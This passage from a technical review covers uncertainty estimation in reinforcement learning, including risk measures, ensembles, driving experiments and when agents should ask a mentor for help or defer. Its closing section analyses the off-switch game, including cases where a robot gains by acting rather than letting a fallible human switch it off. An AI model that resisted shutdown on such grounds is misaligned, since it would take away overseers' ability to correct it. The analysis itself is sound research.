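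"Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning" adds four methods to DQN. Dropout and an ensemble both use the variance of several mean predictions to estimate epistemic uncertainty, and the average predicted spread to estimate aleatoric uncertainty. Deep kernel learning feeds the network's features into a Gaussian process, whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. An evidential network estimates how densely the training data surround a state and converts this into a number of observations, n. It then takes a weighted average of its prediction and a very uncertain prior that counts as one observation, so the prior has a tenth of the weight when n = 9 and most of it when n is near 0.

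The tests used three control tasks, with five runs each. To create unfamiliar states, Charpentier and colleagues replaced the agent's observations with random noise.

| Method | Epistemic estimate fell during training | Epistemic sampling learned faster than aleatoric sampling | Detected unfamiliar states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | No | Yes | No |
| Ensemble | No | Yes | No |
| Deep kernel learning | No | Not applicable (one estimate only) | Yes |
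| Evidential network | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The ensemble's failure matters most because so many other methods rely on ensembles. Disagreement among its members did not reliably identify pure noise, which is about as unfamiliar as an input can be. Its networks were trained independently, without the fixed random priors that Hoel and colleagues use, so the result doesn't rule out better ensembles. But it does show that training several networks is not enough by itself to detect unfamiliar inputs reliably. Epistemic sampling still worked better than aleatoric sampling for the ensemble, so an estimate can be useful for exploration even if it doesn't reliably identify such inputs.

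The evidential network passed every test, but the tests don't establish that it measures the posterior variance of value. Its count depends on how familiar the current state is, not on what the agent knows about later states, so it could give low uncertainty for a familiar state that leads to unfamiliar ones. Charpentier and colleagues also rescaled each method's epistemic estimates to lie between 0 and 1 before comparing them during training, so the comparison shows whether an estimate falls but not whether it is the right size. When they disturbed the agents' actions instead of their observations, none of the methods was guaranteed to give higher uncertainty, and this was the hardest kind of change to detect.

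*Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* compares an ensemble with a known answer. Fifty quantile learners estimated the mean of normally distributed samples, starting from the same prior as an exact Bayesian calculation. The variance of their means and the exact posterior variance both went to zero, but at different rates, partly because of the learning rate. The ensemble's aleatoric estimate was close to the true variance but slightly low, because quantile methods tend to miss the tails of a distribution. So even in a one-step problem, disagreement among ensemble members may correctly rank estimates by how uncertain they are without matching the exact posterior variance.

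The problem was still open for deep networks in 2026. Diaz-Bone and colleagues report difficulties at three stages: representing epistemic uncertainty, passing it back through the Bellman equation, and using it to choose actions. On an artificial prediction task, they compared an ensemble with two versions of an epistemic neural network. The version with a different kind of random prior gave better-calibrated uncertainty estimates, so the choice of prior matters outside ensembles too.

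### Leakage between the estimates

Randomness in the returns can also add to the ensemble's disagreement through ordinary training. Suppose each member estimates a mean return by moving a tenth of the way toward every return it samples, and returns have a variance of 25. Each new return moves the estimate again, so it never settles, and its long-run variance is 0.1/(2 − 0.1) times 25, or about 1.3. If the members sample different returns, their disagreement stays near 1.3 however much data they have, although the posterior variance goes to zero. A shrinking step size would remove this disagreement, but deep reinforcement learning agents often keep the step size fixed so that they can follow changing targets.

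*Ensemble-MIX* (2025), which trains several agents together, treats ensemble disagreement as a signal of both kinds of uncertainty. Each agent's random choices add noise to the others' returns, and each agent also lacks knowledge of how the others behave. In support, the paper cites an experiment in which researchers injected noise into an environment and ensemble disagreement identified the noisy states. The method uses disagreement to give less weight to unreliable training data, which doesn't require knowing the source of the uncertainty.

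## The case for one combined measure of uncertainty

Since the two estimates are so hard to keep apart in practice, one may ask whether an agent needs both. Decision theory offers a strong argument that it sometimes doesn't. Suppose an agent has to make a single choice, with no chance to learn anything first and no later decision to improve. It rates returns by a utility function u, which may express aversion to risk, and it maximises expected utility. With M for an environment drawn from the agent's beliefs and D for its data, the expected utility of an action is

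$$\mathbb{E}_{M \mid D}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[u(G) \mid M]\,\big] = \mathbb{E}[u(G) \mid D]$$

The left side averages over chance within each possible environment, then over the environments. The right side uses only the predictive distribution, which is the probability the agent gives to each possible return after accounting for both chance and ignorance. Two actions with the same predictive distribution therefore have the same expected utility, whatever u is. For example, one attempt at either the coin or the untried route from the first section has an expected utility of half of u(0) plus half of u(1), so the agent has no reason to give up any return to get the coin instead of the route for that attempt.

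The predictive distribution has to cover the total return from the choice. If the agent commits in advance to 100 attempts, the coin's total has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, while the route's total is either 0 or 100, with a standard deviation of 50. A risk-averse agent should now prefer the coin. It can tell this from the two distributions of the total, without classifying the uncertainty. But if it added up 100 single-attempt variances of 0.25, it would get a variance of 25 for both options and miss the difference.

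### Merging when the data are fixed

The argument applies to an agent that learns only from fixed records. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, point out that such an agent has reason to be cautious both because its model is unreliable for unfamiliar actions and because some familiar actions are risky. Their algorithm, 1R2R, uses one risk measure for both problems, whereas earlier methods used a separate technique for each.

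1R2R trains an ensemble of models and treats it as one averaged model. At each simulated step, it draws several next states and makes those with low values more likely. With CVaR at level α, it keeps only the worst fraction α of them. The policy then trains on this pessimistic experience along with the real data. The next states vary widely if the models disagree or if each model predicts a lot of randomness, so the policy learns to avoid both kinds of situation.

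Rigter and colleagues prove that the variance from chance and the variance from the models' disagreement add when next states are normally distributed. Suppose the value rises by 1 for each unit of the next state, and the next state has a standard deviation of 3 from chance and 4 from the models' disagreement. The combined standard deviation is 5, and CVaR at α = 0.1 lies about 8.8 below the mean. It would lie equally far below the mean if chance alone produced a standard deviation of 5.

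The experiments tested the algorithm on simulated currency trading and HIV treatment, with five training runs each. One comparison removed the risk aversion, and another replaced the ensemble with a single model, which left only the aversion to chance.

| Version | Currency, worst 10% of runs | Currency, average | HIV, worst 10% of runs | HIV, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1R2R with CVaR | 64.0 | 78.8 | 53.9 | 73.5 |
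| No risk aversion | 31.4 | 99.7 | 41.2 | 56.7 |
| Single model | 61.3 | 80.1 | 47.3 | 64.3 |

In the currency task, nearly all of the benefit comes from aversion to chance, which lowers the average return by a fifth. In the HIV task, the ensemble also helps, and risk aversion raises even the average return. On robot tasks, training often failed or did worse without risk aversion. Those tasks have no randomness, so risk aversion could only penalise ignorance there. But Rigter and colleagues tuned their settings by running policies in the real environment, which an agent limited to recorded data could not do.

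### Beliefs as part of the state

For an agent that learns as it goes, the same argument leads to Bayes-adaptive planning. The planner adds the agent's belief b about its environment to the state and solves an ordinary Bellman equation:

$$V(s,b) = \max_a\, \mathbb{E}\big[\,r + \gamma V(s',b') \,\big|\, s, a, b\,\big]$$

The expectation averages over the environments that b allows, and b′ is the belief after a Bayesian update on the new reward and state. This turns an unknown environment into a known one with many more states. The best policy in it has the highest possible expected return under the agent's prior. The equation contains no exploration bonus or variance term.

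Suppose that in each round the agent can take a sure payment of 0.9 or try the route, which is equally likely to pay 1 every time or 0 every time. With ten rounds left, trying the route once and then keeping the better option yields 10 if the route is good and 9 × 0.9 = 8.1 if it is bad. The average is 9.05, slightly more than the 9 from sure payments, so the agent tries the route. With eight rounds left, trying the route yields an average of 7.15, less than the 7.2 from sure payments, so the agent doesn't try it. The posterior variance of the route's payoff is 0.25 in both cases, so a bonus based on that variance alone would be the same. If the coin replaced the route, the agent would never choose it, because a toss wouldn't change b.

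The drawback is the amount of computation. With two possible observations per step, there are more than a million histories after 20 steps, and each may lead to a different belief. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* describes learning over the whole belief distribution as intractable in all but the smallest problems. Exploration bonuses and separate variance estimates partly substitute for this calculation. Although the planner has one objective, it still distinguishes chance from ignorance, because the belief b records what the agent could learn.

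### Avoiding risk while learning

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, replace the expected return in this problem with the CVaR of the total return. They prove that this CVaR equals the expected return against an adversary that can make both bad environments and bad luck within each environment more likely. The adversary can multiply the probability of any run by at most 1/α in total. With α = 0.25, for example, it could double the probability of a bad environment and also double the probability of an unlucky transition in it. Because the limit applies to both changes together, the agent guards against the combination that would lower its expected return the most.

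Their algorithm searches a tree of possible moves by the agent, the adversary and chance. They tested it in a betting game with six rounds and a starting sum of 10. The agent's belief about its chance of winning a bet has a mean of 10/11, but most of the probability lies near 0 and 1. Losing the first bet is therefore strong evidence that the chance of winning is low. The probability of two losses in a row is 5 percent under this belief and 0.8 percent under the posterior-mean model.

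With α = 0.03, a planner that used the posterior-mean model ended up with nothing in its worst 3 percent of games. The risk-averse Bayes-adaptive planner kept 9.98 because it hardly bet. In a driving task with unknown traffic and α = 0.2, it averaged 27.8 over its worst fifth of trips, compared with 20.4 for planning on the posterior-mean model and 21.5 for a Bayes-adaptive planner that maximised expected return. Over all trips, it averaged 38.3, while the planner that maximised expected return averaged 50.2. In every test, the real environment was drawn from the agent's own prior, so these results don't show what happens if the prior is wrong.

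Merging the two kinds of uncertainty therefore works better in the full belief state than in the averaged model. 1R2R uses the averaged model, so it cannot represent how one loss makes another more likely.

### Composite risk in ensembles

Agents with large networks cannot plan over all possible beliefs, but they can combine the return distributions in an ensemble. In *SENTINEL*, Eriksson, Basu and colleagues (2021) calculate a risk measure for each member's distribution, then apply a second risk measure to the results. They call this composite risk. With CVaR for both measures, it is the average return in each member's worst runs, averaged again over the most pessimistic members. They prove that if the second measure is a plain average, composite risk reduces to the additive formulation that earlier work used.

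Composite risk gives one number, but it doesn't treat chance and ignorance alike. With CVaR at α = 0.8 within each environment and at α = 0.5 across environments, the coin scores 0.375, which is the average of the worst 80 percent of tosses in its only possible environment. The route scores 0 in one environment and 1 in the other, so its composite score is 0. It would be 0.5 if the second measure were a plain average. For a single attempt, an expected-utility maximiser would be indifferent between the coin and the route, but composite risk ranks the route below the coin and the additive version ranks it above.

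Eriksson and colleagues tested an ensemble of four C51 networks on a simulated highway with ten other cars, over 20 runs.

| Agent | Average crashes | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Single C51 network, no risk aversion | 840 | 26.0 |
| Ensemble, no risk aversion | 617 | 26.6 |
| Ensemble, additive risk | 646 | 26.8 |
| Ensemble, composite risk | 341 | 27.4 |

Additive risk did not reduce crashes compared with the ensemble alone, while composite risk nearly halved them. Composite risk also raised the return, because the reward penalises unsafe driving. The result supports extra caution where the ensemble members disagree. It gives weaker support for ignoring the source of uncertainty, since the successful agent applied a separate risk measure to each source.

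Malekzadeh, Hou and Plataniotis (2023), in *A Unified Uncertainty-Aware Exploration*, include the agent's belief in the return distribution. Their network models returns as a mixture of normal distributions with uncertain parameters and summarises the belief about those parameters by its moments. The agent picks the action whose resulting distribution has the highest mean minus variance. Over ten runs on two Atari games with rare rewards and a driving simulator, it earned more reward than three other agents: one that acted on epistemic uncertainty, one that used the fading bonus of Mavrin and colleagues, and one that used a weighted sum of both kinds of uncertainty.

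The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of merging, because the new agent also had a different network and training loss. The rule is also odd for exploration, since if the combined variance includes ignorance, subtracting it discourages the agent from trying anything unfamiliar. Doubling every reward doubles the means but quadruples the variances, so with the penalty's weight fixed at 1, the agent's choice can change even though the problem is the same.

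### Which risk measures allow a Bellman equation

A simpler method would score each policy by a risk measure of its value across possible environments and compute that score recursively. The Bellman equation would keep its form, with the risk measure replacing the average over environments. Benyamine and colleagues worked out when this is possible for risk measures that depend only on the probability distribution of the value and never fall when the value rises in every environment. They assume that the unknown transition probabilities at different states are independent and can vary continuously.

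If the environment is unknown but fixed, only the worst case and the best case have such an equation. If the transition probabilities are redrawn at every step, the expectation has one too. Quantiles, CVaR and the entropic risk measure, which is based on exponential utility, have none in either setting.

In the start-state example from the first section, the average value does not solve the averaged Bellman equation. With γ = 0.9 and every probability x of staying equally likely, the average value is 2.56, but putting this into the equation gives 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 2.56, or 2.15. The worst-case value of 1, at x = 0, and the best-case value of 10, at x = 1, do solve the corresponding Bellman equations.

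CVaR fails for a different reason. Benyamine and colleagues prove that any suitable risk measure must be additive for independent quantities, and CVaR is not. Suppose two independent values are each equally likely to be 0 or 10. At α = 0.5, CVaR is the average of the worst half of outcomes, so each value has a CVaR of 0, but their sum has a CVaR of 5.

The theorem is consistent with the uncertainty Bellman equation, which computes a variance using a second quantity, the mean value. It also allows equations on enlarged states, such as the Bayes-adaptive one, and nested risk measures, which apply a risk measure again at every step. *Evolving Robustness–Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) obtains a Bellman equation by applying a risk measure to the posterior at each state. Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement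 Learning*, show that such values tend to be too low, with an error that grows with risk aversion and shrinks as data accumulate. Nested scores are harder to interpret because they can depend on the order in which rewards arrive.

The expectation is the only option between the two extremes for combining both kinds of uncertainty into one measure. Its equation is correct only if the environment is redrawn at random at each step. An agent that uses the equation in a fixed environment gets a simple recursion by treating its ignorance of the environment as randomness in the environment.

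### Does the distinction depend on the model?

Some researchers doubt that there are two distinct kinds of uncertainty. In *Position*, a paper on language-model agents, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) show that common definitions contradict each other. In one of their examples, the beliefs are the same as for the untried route, with a success probability of either 0 or 1. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement between the possible models, but close to its minimum if it means the number of models still possible, because only two remain. A third group of definitions, based on distance from the training data, gives no fixed answer.

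Definitions of aleatoric uncertainty also conflict. If someone fits a straight line to curved data, some error remains however much data they collect. Some definitions count this error as irreducible, while others don't, because a better model would remove it. Estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are hard to separate as well. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments with image classifiers in which the two estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999.

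Kirchhof and colleagues are mainly concerned with conversation. A user who asks when the first Harry Potter film came out may not say in which country. No amount of training will settle the right date from those words alone, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. But the chatbot can remove it by asking which country the user means. Kirchhof and colleagues draw on a 2009 paper by Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who concluded that the labels only express which uncertainties the modeller intends to reduce. Kirchhof and colleagues accept that the terms remain useful, for example in choosing training data, but advise researchers to start from the practical task.

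### When the source of uncertainty matters

The Harry Potter example also illustrates the reply. The label may depend on the model, but once the agent's possible actions and observations are fixed, there is a fact about whether any of them would change its prediction in time to improve a decision. A chatbot that is unsure of the country should ask. If the user wants it to predict a fair coin toss, it may be just as unsure between two answers, but asking a question won't help.

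The same holds for an agent that can learn by trying. With ten rounds left and a sure payment of 0.9 available, it should try the route once but never the coin. The next payoff has the same predictive distribution for both, so a rule that uses only this distribution must make the same first move in both cases and will be wrong in one. Expected-utility theory avoids this error because it compares whole plans, and the plan to try once and then keep the better option has a different distribution of returns for the route than for the coin.

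Merging the two kinds of uncertainty is harmless if new information could not improve any later decision and the agent cannot ask for information or wait before the present one. The agent must also work with the distribution of the whole return, including any dependence between steps, and its designer must want it to treat chance and ignorance the same way. Some methods treat them differently. *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) uses one measure for chance and another for uncertainty about the environment. *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also has two layers of risk, with beliefs that the agent updates as it trains.

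A planner that includes its beliefs in the state can combine return variance and uncertainty about expected value in its objective even when it can learn, because it calculates the benefit of learning. An agent like 1R2R cannot calculate that benefit, so its combined penalty is reasonable only while its data are fixed.

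## Which uncertainty should make an agent stop, and which should make it ask for help?

An agent that is unsure about its next move can carry on, switch to a fallback policy such as braking, or ask a mentor. It chooses between the first two by comparing their distributions of returns. Asking the mentor helps only if the answer could change that choice.

The value of asking is therefore the expected return of the best choice after the answer, averaged over the possible answers, minus the expected return of the best choice now:

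$$\text{value of asking} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{answer}}\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[G \mid a, \text{answer}]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[G \mid a]$$

Here a is either carrying on or switching to the fallback. An agent that maximises its expected return should ask for help when this value exceeds the burden of asking, such as the use of the mentor's time. Dearden and colleagues used the same kind of calculation to decide which action to try next.

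### What an answer is worth

In the earlier example, an agent in state s1 wins 10 with probability p and otherwise gets 0. Agent One believes that p is either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability, and Agent Two knows that it is 0.5. Suppose a fallback gives either agent a guaranteed return of 4. Carrying on has an expected return of 5 for both, so without advice both carry on.

Suppose a mentor knows p. If Agent One asks and learns that p is 0.8, it carries on and expects 8. If it learns that p is 0.2, carrying on is worth only 2, so it takes the fallback and gets 4. The average is 6, compared with 5 if it carries on without asking, so asking is worth 1. Agent Two already knows p, so asking is worth 0.

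A mentor who can foresee the outcome is more useful. After asking, either agent would continue if a win was coming and take the fallback if a loss was coming, for an average return of 7. Asking this mentor is worth 2 to each agent. The table repeats the calculation for other fallbacks.

| Return of the fallback | Mentor knows p: value to Agent One | Mentor knows p: value to Agent Two | Mentor foresees the outcome: value to either |
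|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Agent One's posterior variance of value is 9 in every row. But when the fallback is 1, even Agent One gains nothing from learning p, because carrying on is better whatever p is. Posterior variance is therefore only a proxy for the value of asking.

If the fallback's return is certain, learning the expected return from carrying on is worth at most half the posterior standard deviation of that expected return, or 1.5 for Agent One. This is because the larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half the distance between them. On average, the answer doesn't change the sum of the two options' values, and it increases the distance between them by at most one standard deviation. Which variance matters depends on what the mentor knows. If the mentor can foresee the outcome, the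 same argument gives a limit of half the total predictive standard deviation, or 2.5.

An answer can also improve later decisions. Suppose Agent One will reach s1 twice. If it learns p first, it expects 12 in total. Without a mentor, its best plan is to carry on the first time, then carry on again after a win or take the fallback after a loss. This plan yields 10.4 on average, so asking is worth 1.6, which is less than 2 because the agent also learns from its own first attempt.

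Agents that seek advice usually rely on a simpler signal. In *Methodical Advice Collection and Reuse in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a student agent can ask a teacher only a limited number of times. The student uses an estimate of its epistemic uncertainty to decide whether to ask, reuse earlier advice through a learned model of the teacher, or follow its own policy. The paper notes that the student could base this decision on value of information instead.

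### How variance limits go wrong

The next table shows what happens when an agent asks for help because a variance exceeds a limit. The prize is still 10, the fallback is worth 4, and the mentor knows p.

| Belief about p | Average return variance | Posterior variance of value | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for certain | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 16 | 9 | 1 |
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 25 | 2 |
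| 0.6 or 1 | 12 | 4 | 0 |

An agent that asks for help whenever return variance exceeds 20 asks only in the first case, where it has nothing to learn, so it misses the third case, where the answer is most valuable. Asking whenever posterior variance exceeds 5 gives the right decision in all four cases, as long as the penalty for asking is small. With a limit of 3, the agent would also ask in the last case, where carrying on is better for both values of p.

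In the first case, the agent never stops asking unnecessary questions, because more data cannot reduce the return variance. If each question reduces its reward by 0.1, the agent loses 100 over 1,000 visits and gains nothing. This loss grows steadily, like the regret in Osband and colleagues' lemma. In the third case, the agent would never need to ask again after a single answer.

A trained network may predict a narrow return distribution in unfamiliar states, as explained earlier. An agent that relies on return variance may therefore also carry on in those states without asking for help.

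Disagreement in an ensemble can also mislead an agent, especially if it measures something other than value. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) examines a rule from an earlier method, Ensemble-DAgger, in simulated driving. The rule has the agent ask a human for help when the ensemble's proposed actions vary by more than a set limit. In one illustrated run, the rule failed to predict a safety violation at one step and requested help at another where the agent was driving correctly. Two steps don't establish an error rate, but actions can vary widely even when all of them are safe, for example if half of the ensemble would pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right.

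An agent makes the opposite mistake if it stops only when epistemic uncertainty is high. Suppose an action earns 10 with probability 0.99 and otherwise loses 500, and the agent knows these odds exactly. Its posterior variance is 0, so a limit on epistemic uncertainty will not stop it. Maximising expected return won't stop it either, because the action's expected return is 4.9 and the fallback is worth 4. But the mean of the worst tenth of returns is −41. If the designer wants the agent to avoid ruin, the agent should take the fallback, and it has no reason to ask a mentor who knows only the same odds.

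### When chance should count

The gamble above shows why return variance can be a reason to stop. Someone who repeats it 100 times has a 63 percent chance of losing 500 at least once. If the first such loss makes it impossible to continue, there are no later wins to offset it. Here too, CVaR is a better warning than variance, because variance also increases with unexpectedly high returns.

Uncertainty about expected value is also a reason for a cautious agent to stop when nobody can answer its question. In a single choice, this uncertainty then matters as much as return variance, as the previous section explained.

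An agent facing a chance outcome can have reason to ask for help if the mentor has information the agent lacks. A driver at a blind corner may know exactly how often cars come through and still benefit from asking someone who can see around it. The driver's uncertainty is aleatoric given what the driver can observe, but the person who can see around the corner may have little or no uncertainty.

An agent may also be able to wait until the outcome is known. Suppose Agent Two can give up 1 unit of reward to slow down and see whether it is going to win before it must commit. It then gets 9 if it sees a win coming, and 3 if it sees a loss coming and takes the fallback. The average is 6, which is better than the 5 it expects from carrying on at once, although it learns nothing new about p. Slowing down helps because the outcome is uncertain and the agent can still take the fallback once it knows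 the outcome. If it could no longer turn back by then, slowing down would only reduce its return by 1.

### Simulated intersections

In 2021, Hoel and colleagues tested a fallback rule that uses both kinds of uncertainty. A simulated 12-metre truck approaches an intersection where obstacles block its view, and it must yield to crossing cars. Every second, the agent chooses to stop, keep its speed or go. The truck follows that choice only if the agent's estimates of return variance and epistemic uncertainty are both below set limits. Otherwise, the truck stops before the intersection if it still can. If it is too late to stop there, the truck follows the agent's choice anyway, so high uncertainty makes it stop only if the agent detects it early enough.

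Crossing earned a reward of 10, and a collision earned −10. The other cars did not react to the truck, which caused more collisions than normal driving would and made differences between agents easier to measure. Each agent trained for three million steps and was then tested in 1,000 runs. The results are averages over five training seeds.

One experiment with light traffic shows the benefit of being able to stop later. Two agents had both learned that a collision was possible. The one that maximised expected return drove through at full speed when it saw no cars. It took 15.8 seconds on average to cross but collided in 10.8 percent of runs. The other, trained on the worse half of returns, slowed down before the blocked area so that it could still stop. It took 24.0 seconds on average and collided in 0.1 percent of runs.

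The first agent's behaviour follows from its rewards. With a discount factor of 0.95 per second, a successful crossing is worth about 4.4 at the start if it takes 16 seconds and 2.9 if it takes 24. The delay therefore lowers the expected return by about 1.5, while a one in ten risk of collision lowers it by only about 1. Risk aversion helps in this test partly because it makes up for a mild collision penalty. Hoel and colleagues considered a larger penalty but warned that rewards of very different sizes can disrupt training.

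In dense traffic of the kind seen in training, tighter limits reduced collisions but slowed the truck. The limits in the table are standard deviations, in the same units as the rewards.

| Limit on the spread of returns | Limit on ensemble disagreement about value | Collisions (%) | Crossing time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.9 | 32.0 |
| 3.0 | None | 0.6 | 33.8 |
| 2.0 | None | 0.5 | 38.4 |
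| 1.5 | None | 0.3 | 47.2 |
| 1.0 | None | 0.0 | 71.1 |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 48.9 |

Tightening the return limit from 1.5 to 1.0 removed the remaining collisions but added 24 seconds to the crossing. Keeping it at 1.5 and adding an epistemic limit also removed them, and added less than 2 seconds. A single quantile network with a return limit of 1.0 also had no collisions and took 61.2 seconds, so limiting return variance alone doesn't always slow the crossing as much as it does in the table. Hoel and colleagues suggest that the epistemic limit catches situations the agent seldom saw in training. The evidence about how much each limit contributes is limited, because the collision rate with the 1.5 return limit alone was already only 3 in 1,000 and the comparison doesn't include an epistemic limit alone.

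In one example, a car had slowed behind another that was turning off the road. The agent expected the slowed car to turn as well, but its estimate of the return from going included a small chance of a collision and had a variance of 12. With the variance limit set below 12, the agent's truck stopped. Because the agent chooses again every second, stopping also gave it time to see where the car was going.

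To test unfamiliar traffic, Hoel and colleagues gradually raised the maximum speed of the crossing cars from 15 m/s, the highest in training, to 25 m/s. The truck started close to the intersection with a clear view, to keep chance from affecting the results. Without a limit on epistemic uncertainty, collisions increased sharply as the cars got faster. A strict limit kept collisions close to zero, but more runs timed out because the truck kept waiting. In one case, the agent would have pulled out in front of a car approaching at 23 m/s, but the limit made the truck wait.

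Hoel and colleagues varied only the epistemic limit in this test, and they report no test of a return-variance limit alone on the faster traffic. The results therefore show that an epistemic limit can work in unfamiliar traffic, but they don't establish that a return-variance limit would fail there. They also designed the test to remove the kind of uncertainty that return variance measures.

Two earlier studies from the same group also used only ensemble disagreement. In *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation* (2020), an agent trained on one-way highway traffic met oncoming vehicles, and its uncertainty rose to about ten times the safety limit. A stopped vehicle and a speeding one also caused collisions when the agent ignored its uncertainty. *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections*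 (2020) found that disagreement could flag some situations the agent had not learned well, even when they were within the range of the training data.

*Stochasticity in Motion* (2024) used an ensemble of three models to predict the paths of road users. Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty were both higher in scenes unlike the training data, but epistemic uncertainty identified these scenes most clearly. With one exception, its median in these scenes was above the upper quartile for ordinary scenes. A limit on aleatoric uncertainty might therefore detect some unfamiliar traffic, although the study measured uncertainty about paths rather than returns.

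### Expert advice triggered by both measures

Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, train an agent to drive through simulated intersections without traffic lights, using a camera and a laser scanner. During training, if either its epistemic or its aleatoric uncertainty is high compared with recent values, the agent asks an expert program what to do. The epistemic measure covers all the actions available in a state. The aleatoric measure is the variance of the worst part of the return distribution for the action the agent intends to take.

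The expert has access to the full state of the traffic, including vehicles hidden from the agent's sensors. It can therefore predict some of what looks like chance to the agent, so the agent has good reason to ask for help when return variance is high. But the expert is available only in training. After that, the agent must rely on its own sensors, so it needs a cautious policy for situations where only the expert would have known that the road was clear.

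At first, the agent followed the expert for one step at a time, and advice made little difference. With five steps of advice followed by at least five steps alone, the success rate rose from 67 to 74 percent in fairly dense traffic and from 55 to 61 percent in the densest. These agents could ask for advice during up to half of the training steps. When the limit was three quarters, the success rates fell to 64 and 47 percent, below those of the agent without advice. Abouelazm and colleagues attribute this to overreliance on the expert.

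The experiments don't show which kind of uncertainty made the advice useful, because no reported version uses only one of the two triggers. The adaptive limits also make it hard for the agent to stop asking. Each limit is a percentile of recent uncertainty, so once uncertainty levels off, about one step in ten still exceeds a 90th-percentile limit, even if the agent has nothing left to learn. The advice budget and the pauses between requests therefore have to keep the number of questions down.

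Abouelazm and colleagues also tested return variance as a reason to stop, by making the trained agent brake whenever the variance exceeded the 90th percentile of values from a validation set. One version of the agent succeeded 76 percent of the time with this rule and 73.5 percent without it. The other succeeded 71 percent of the time with the rule, but one configuration of it had reached 72.6 percent without the rule. These differences are smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which was 4 to 5 percentage points. Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing return variance alone in unfamiliar conditions, because the test intersections were new to the agent. But only the road layouts were new, and the traffic resembled that seen in training.

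### Clarification and deferral in language-model agents

Agents built on large language models may also have to choose between continuing a task and asking a person. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reviews 120 papers on uncertainty in language models and agents. It distinguishes clarification, in which the agent asks a question and keeps control, from deferral, in which someone else makes the decision.

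Asking for clarification suits ambiguous requests, like the earlier question about the first Harry Potter film, because the user knows what they meant. If the agent lacks a fact that the user doesn't know either, looking it up may help more than asking. Lin and colleagues classify ambiguity as aleatoric, so ambiguous requests are another case in which aleatoric uncertainty is worth asking about because the mentor, here the user, has information the agent lacks.

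One method in the survey picks the question with the highest expected information gain about the user's intent, and the agent asks it only if that gain outweighs the burden of asking. But information gain can differ from the value of asking. Learning p gives Agent One exactly one bit of information whatever the fallback is worth, but if the fallback is worth 1, that bit doesn't change the agent's decision. Lin and colleagues therefore add that the best question is the one that most reduces uncertainty relevant to the decision.

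An agent should defer to an expert if its own expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the penalty for asking. Suppose a more skilful mentor could take Agent Two's place at s1 and win 70 percent of the time. Deferring would be worth 2, even though Agent Two knows its own odds exactly. Neither of Agent Two's variances would show this, because both describe only what happens if the agent itself acts.

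Castagna (2025), in *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, warns that a teacher's advice may become outdated as the student agent improves, and may then replace better actions the student has already learned.

Many systems estimate the risk of failure and intervene when it passes a limit. Lin and colleagues point out that this works only if the benefit of intervening rises with the risk. For example, two tasks may be equally likely to fail, but in one a quick question would prevent the failure, while in the other the agent has already sent a damaging email. The two agents at s1 also have the same 50 percent risk of failure, but asking a mentor who knows p is worth 1 for one agent and 0 for the other. To be useful, a risk estimate must also rise before the agent does something irreversible.

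Even a good uncertainty estimate has no effect if the agent's control system doesn't use it. The survey describes a benchmark in which robotic agents went ahead with tasks despite uncertainty about what they perceived and what was physically possible. Lin and colleagues tested the confidence that four language models stated while working on tasks of up to 50 steps. This confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number, so stated confidence alone is a weak basis for deciding when to ask for help.

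### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses why a robot might let a human overrule it. The robot can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's objective is to maximise the human's utility, but it is uncertain about the plan's utility, U. Being switched off has a utility of 0.

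A rational human allows the plan if U is positive and otherwise switches the robot off. The robot's incentive to wait, compared with its best alternative, is then

$$\Delta = \min\big\{\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\Pr(U>0),\; \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\Pr(U<0)\big\}$$

This is the value of asking when the fallback is being switched off. For Agent One, subtracting the fallback's return of 4 from the two possible values of carrying on gives a U of either 4 or −2. The incentive is then the smaller of 2 and 1, which matches the earlier value of 1. If the fallback were worth 1, U would be either 7 or 1, so the human would never intervene and the incentive would be 0. If chance still affects the plan's outcome and the human cannot foresee it, U is an expected utility, so return variance doesn't enter the formula.

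Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to the theorem that free information never has a negative expected value. They point out that the human may also know facts the robot lacks, so the robot's uncertainty can be about those facts as well as the human's preferences.

Real people make mistakes. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. The paper models a human who allows a plan with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−U/b</sup>), where a higher b means more mistakes. Waiting is still worth 0.49 to Agent One when b = 2, but it is worth −0.02 when b = 5, so the agent then does slightly better by going ahead. Agent Two is certain that U is 1, so it gains nothing by waiting for a perfect human and loses 0.38 by waiting for one with b = 2.

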